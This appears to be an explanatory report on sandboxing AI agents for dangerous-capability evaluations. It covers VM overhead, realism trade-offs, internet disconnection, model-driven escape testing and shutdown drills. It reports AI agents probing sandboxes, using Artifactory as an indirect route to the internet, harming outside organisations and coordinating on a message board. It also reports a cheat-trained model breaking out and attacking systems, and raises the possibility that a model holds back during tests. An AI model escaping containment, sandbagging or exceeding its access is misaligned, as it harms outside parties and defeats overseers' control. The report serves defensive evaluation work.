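METR has published some measurements of the slowdown in its strictest microVMs, which record each program before letting it start. With half a processor core, a loop that started one program after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without the recording. At those rates, a job that starts 10,000 small programs in turn, as compiling software can, would take nearly five minutes instead of 24 seconds. The difference shrank when several loops ran at once and disappeared at 64 loops. The delay would be acceptable in many evaluations, but it might change the result of a test with a tight time limit.

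The larger drawback is that confinement makes the test environment less realistic. Some of METR's microVMs can't run older 32-bit programs, and in some a web browser won't start with its own sandbox on. On one of METR's filtered networks, every port appears open when an agent scans another computer, because the proxy accepts each connection before it has reached the destination. Looking for open ports is often the first step in a break-in, so a hacking test on that network could badly understate what a model can do. People also can't log in at METR's strict level, so human testers have to work at the standard level, which makes it harder to compare them with models.

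An unrealistic test is a safety problem because a company might release a dangerous model after testing it in a sandbox that lacked a real attacker's tools. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet to match the conditions of an attack. After some of the agents acted against real people, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after about two months.

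### Should the sandbox be cut off completely?

The case for full disconnection is that an agent could escape through any outward connection, even one through a service the evaluator trusts. In the 2026 incidents that harmed outside organisations, the agents reached their victims over the internet. A sandbox with no route to the internet doesn't need a filter that could be misconfigured. If the host is disconnected too, even an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine still can't reach the internet.

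That last condition is easy to miss. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July, but they could reach Artifactory, which had it. OpenAI now bars indirect access for high-risk work too, though it still allows a service that supplies stored copies of internet content when a task needs them. An evaluator who depends on another company's model can't disconnect everything, because the harness has to reach that model. The sandbox can be cut off from the harness's network, but the harness remains a possible route out.

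The main argument against disconnection is that it can make a task impossible and so encourage the agent to probe the sandbox. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, but the sandbox blocked access to the online files that the spreadsheet linked to, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to use Artifactory to reach the internet. It failed, but this was the first episode in the sequence that led to the agents' message board.

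Rewarding this behaviour in training can make it more common. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that let it cheat. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Another model made up the result of every command, so the experiment shows what the cheating model would attempt but not whether it could have succeeded. Carelessly cutting off access during training could therefore make future agents harder to confine, even if nothing escapes at the time.

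This is a good reason to fix the tasks, but a weak reason to leave internet access on. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that each task is solvable. They should check this in the final sandbox, with every restriction in place, because a task that can be solved online may be impossible offline. If a task needs outside information, the evaluator can often copy the relevant websites or packages into the sandbox. The evaluator can also tell the agent to report impossible tasks, and give it credit when it does so correctly. None of these measures works perfectly, but an agent that starts probing a disconnected sandbox can do far less harm than one with a route to the internet.

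Some tests need a live internet connection, such as those that measure how well an agent finds current information. These tests are safest with the safety filters on, access limited to the sites the task needs, and a monitor that can end the run. Hacking tests with the filters off should be disconnected from the internet unless the evaluator can explain what a test on a copied or simulated network would fail to measure.

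### Testing the sandbox with an AI model

An evaluator should try to break the sandbox before trusting it. Anthropic recommends using the model that is about to be tested. The model first checks the sandbox's configuration for mistakes, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and it has no internet access. Ideally, the sandbox sits inside a second one, as in SandboxEscapeBench.

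This finds the flaws that matter most, the ones the model to be confined could exploit. But it doesn't fully test the network limits, because Anthropic advises keeping the internet off during the attempt. The evaluator also needs to check that the sandbox can't reach the outside once everything is connected as it will be in the real run. An ordinary program can do this by trying to connect to a list of forbidden destinations, with no risk that it will attack them. Anthropic asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

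Inside gVisor, some controls that would be dangerous in an ordinary container appear to be open, but they are imitations that have no effect on the host. METR therefore advises judging a sandbox test by whether the agent reached the host, not by what it seemed able to access.

An evaluator learns much more from an escape, which shows that the sandbox has a flaw, than from a failed attempt. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of escape per attempt could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it's below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. Even after 1,200 failures in a row, the rate could still be 0.25%, which would give the next 1,200 attempts a 95% chance of producing at least one escape.

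Those figures also apply only if the real runs resemble the test. A newer model may find a gap that the older one missed, and a run that lasts for weeks gives it more time to look for one. A model that wanted to escape later would have a reason to hold back during the test. The sandbox can also change. OpenAI notes that gaps often appear through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and it is working towards having its own models attack its research systems continuously. A passed test is therefore best treated as something that goes out of date.

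The shutdown procedure also needs testing, and *Securing AI testing environments* lists this among its key actions. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind the Hugging Face attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. A drill beforehand might have shown that they needed a complete list of where each model was running.
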